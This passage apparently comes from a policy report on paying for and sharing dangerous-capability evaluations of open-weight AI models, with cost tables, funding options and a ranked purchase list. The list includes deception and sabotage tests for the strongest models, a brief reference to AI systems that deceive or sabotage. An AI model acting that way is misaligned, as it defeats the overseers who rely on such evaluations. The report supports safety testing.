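- a standard set of fields that describe each result and how the evaluator obtained it
- validators, which check that a file follows the format
- converters, which turn logs from common testing programs into the format in one step

The converters work with HELM, lm-eval-harness, and Inspect, which UK AISI develops and releases for free. UK AISI could therefore share suitable results without rewriting its records by hand. Dozens of contributors have already added results to a public repository on Hugging Face.

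If three organisations each ran the $110,000 cyber evaluation on all twelve models, the second and third sets would cost $2.64 million a year. Sharing one set of results would save most of that, though some repeats are worth keeping as a check on the first evaluator. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening tests combined. This is plausible for tests that involve training, which are hard to shorten, but doubtful for agent tests, because using a result twice saves half the cost and shortening already saves 50 to 71%.

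As with biology questions, evaluators cannot safely publish everything from a dangerous-capability test, but they can publish the scores, settings, token use and number of attempts, and share the transcripts only with trusted evaluators. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests a similar approach for companies' internal tests, in which an outside organisation runs the private test and shares only the results.

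Sharing results does not fund tests that nobody has run. Someone also has to prepare the files, so a funder should cover this work in its grants and hold back the last payment until the results are available.

### What each option would have to raise

The next table applies each option to the $6 million budget and to the larger one with uplift studies, repeats and derivatives. It assumes that 200 companies each spend $2 million a year on open-weight models, and that governments buy four of the twelve.

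| Option | For $6 million | For $13.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's budget of $10 million | 60% of it | 133% of it |
| UK AISI's budget of about $80 million | 7.5% of it | 17% of it |
| Fee on each release | $500,000 | $1.1 million |
| Levy on 200 large users | $30,000 each, or 1.5% of their spending | $67,000 each, or 3.3% |
| Pooled fund at 0.05% of capital spending | Contributors that spend $12 billion in total | Contributors that spend $27 billion in total |
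| Credits for rented chips | Up to $2.4 million, with the rest in cash | Up to $4.3 million, with the rest in cash |
| Condition of government purchase | $2 million, leaving a $4 million gap | $4.4 million, leaving an $8.9 million gap |

Several of these sources could easily pay for the basic budget, but the ones that cover every model take time to establish. Donors and credits could fund the first year while a government or a group of companies sets up a lasting fund. A levy on hosts could come later, if Congress or another legislature passed the necessary law.

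### Spending a fixed sum

A funder with limited money should compare each check's price with its chance of changing what people do. A simple rule is:

> value per dollar = chance that the result changes a decision × harm that the change would prevent ÷ cost

Suppose changing a decision would prevent $10 million of harm. To break even, a $10,000 biology check would need a 0.1% chance of changing the decision, a $30,000 cyber range would need 0.3%, limited fine-tuning at $200,000 would need 2%, and a $2 million uplift study would need 20%. An uplift study gives stronger evidence and might prevent more harm, but a funder can buy many other checks for the same money.

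With $1 million for a year of twelve releases, a reasonable order is:

| Order | Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Management, publication and a search for existing results | $96,000 |
| 2 | Biology knowledge, with refusals removed, for all twelve models | $120,000 |
| 3 | The cheap cyber screen for all twelve | $144,000 |
| 4 | A cyber range for the five strongest | $150,000 |
| 5 | Deception or sabotage tests for the same five | $110,000 |
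| 6 | Autonomy tests for the three strongest | $180,000 |
| 7 | Limited worst-case fine-tuning of one model | $200,000 |
| | Total | $1,000,000 |

Biology checks come early because they are cheap and poorly covered, and because a bad result could justify urgent action. The cyber screen helps the funder decide which models to test on a cyber range, as in the staged procedure above. Fine-tuning comes last because it costs as much as 20 biology checks, but the funder should move it up if a model comes close to a danger threshold in the earlier tests.

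The funder should skip any check for which another evaluator has published a good result, and spend the money on the next item. An uplift study costs more than this budget, so the funder would need partners to pay for one if the staged procedure called for it.

A funder with only $100,000 could start with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A biology check and a cyber range for both would cost $70,000 to $80,000 and fill four of the empty entries in the earlier table. The remaining $20,000 to $30,000 could pay for a deception test of one model.

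For each check it did not buy, the funder should publish:

- the model and the missing check
- the estimated price, and how far down the list the money ran out
- whether the funder asked the developer to pay or share private results, and what it answered
- what new evidence would make the check more urgent
- whether another evaluator has the tasks and staff to start if money appears

A hypothetical entry might read: "The biology uplift study of Model A was not bought. Its estimated price was $2 million, and the total budget was $1 million. The developer declined to contribute. Expert review of the model's laboratory advice would come first. No conclusion about uplift is possible."

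The list should appear even if the completed tests found nothing alarming. It would give attackers little help, because an untested model may or may not be useful to them. Other funders would learn more from it. For example, four funders with $500,000 each could find a $2 million study on the list and pay for it together.
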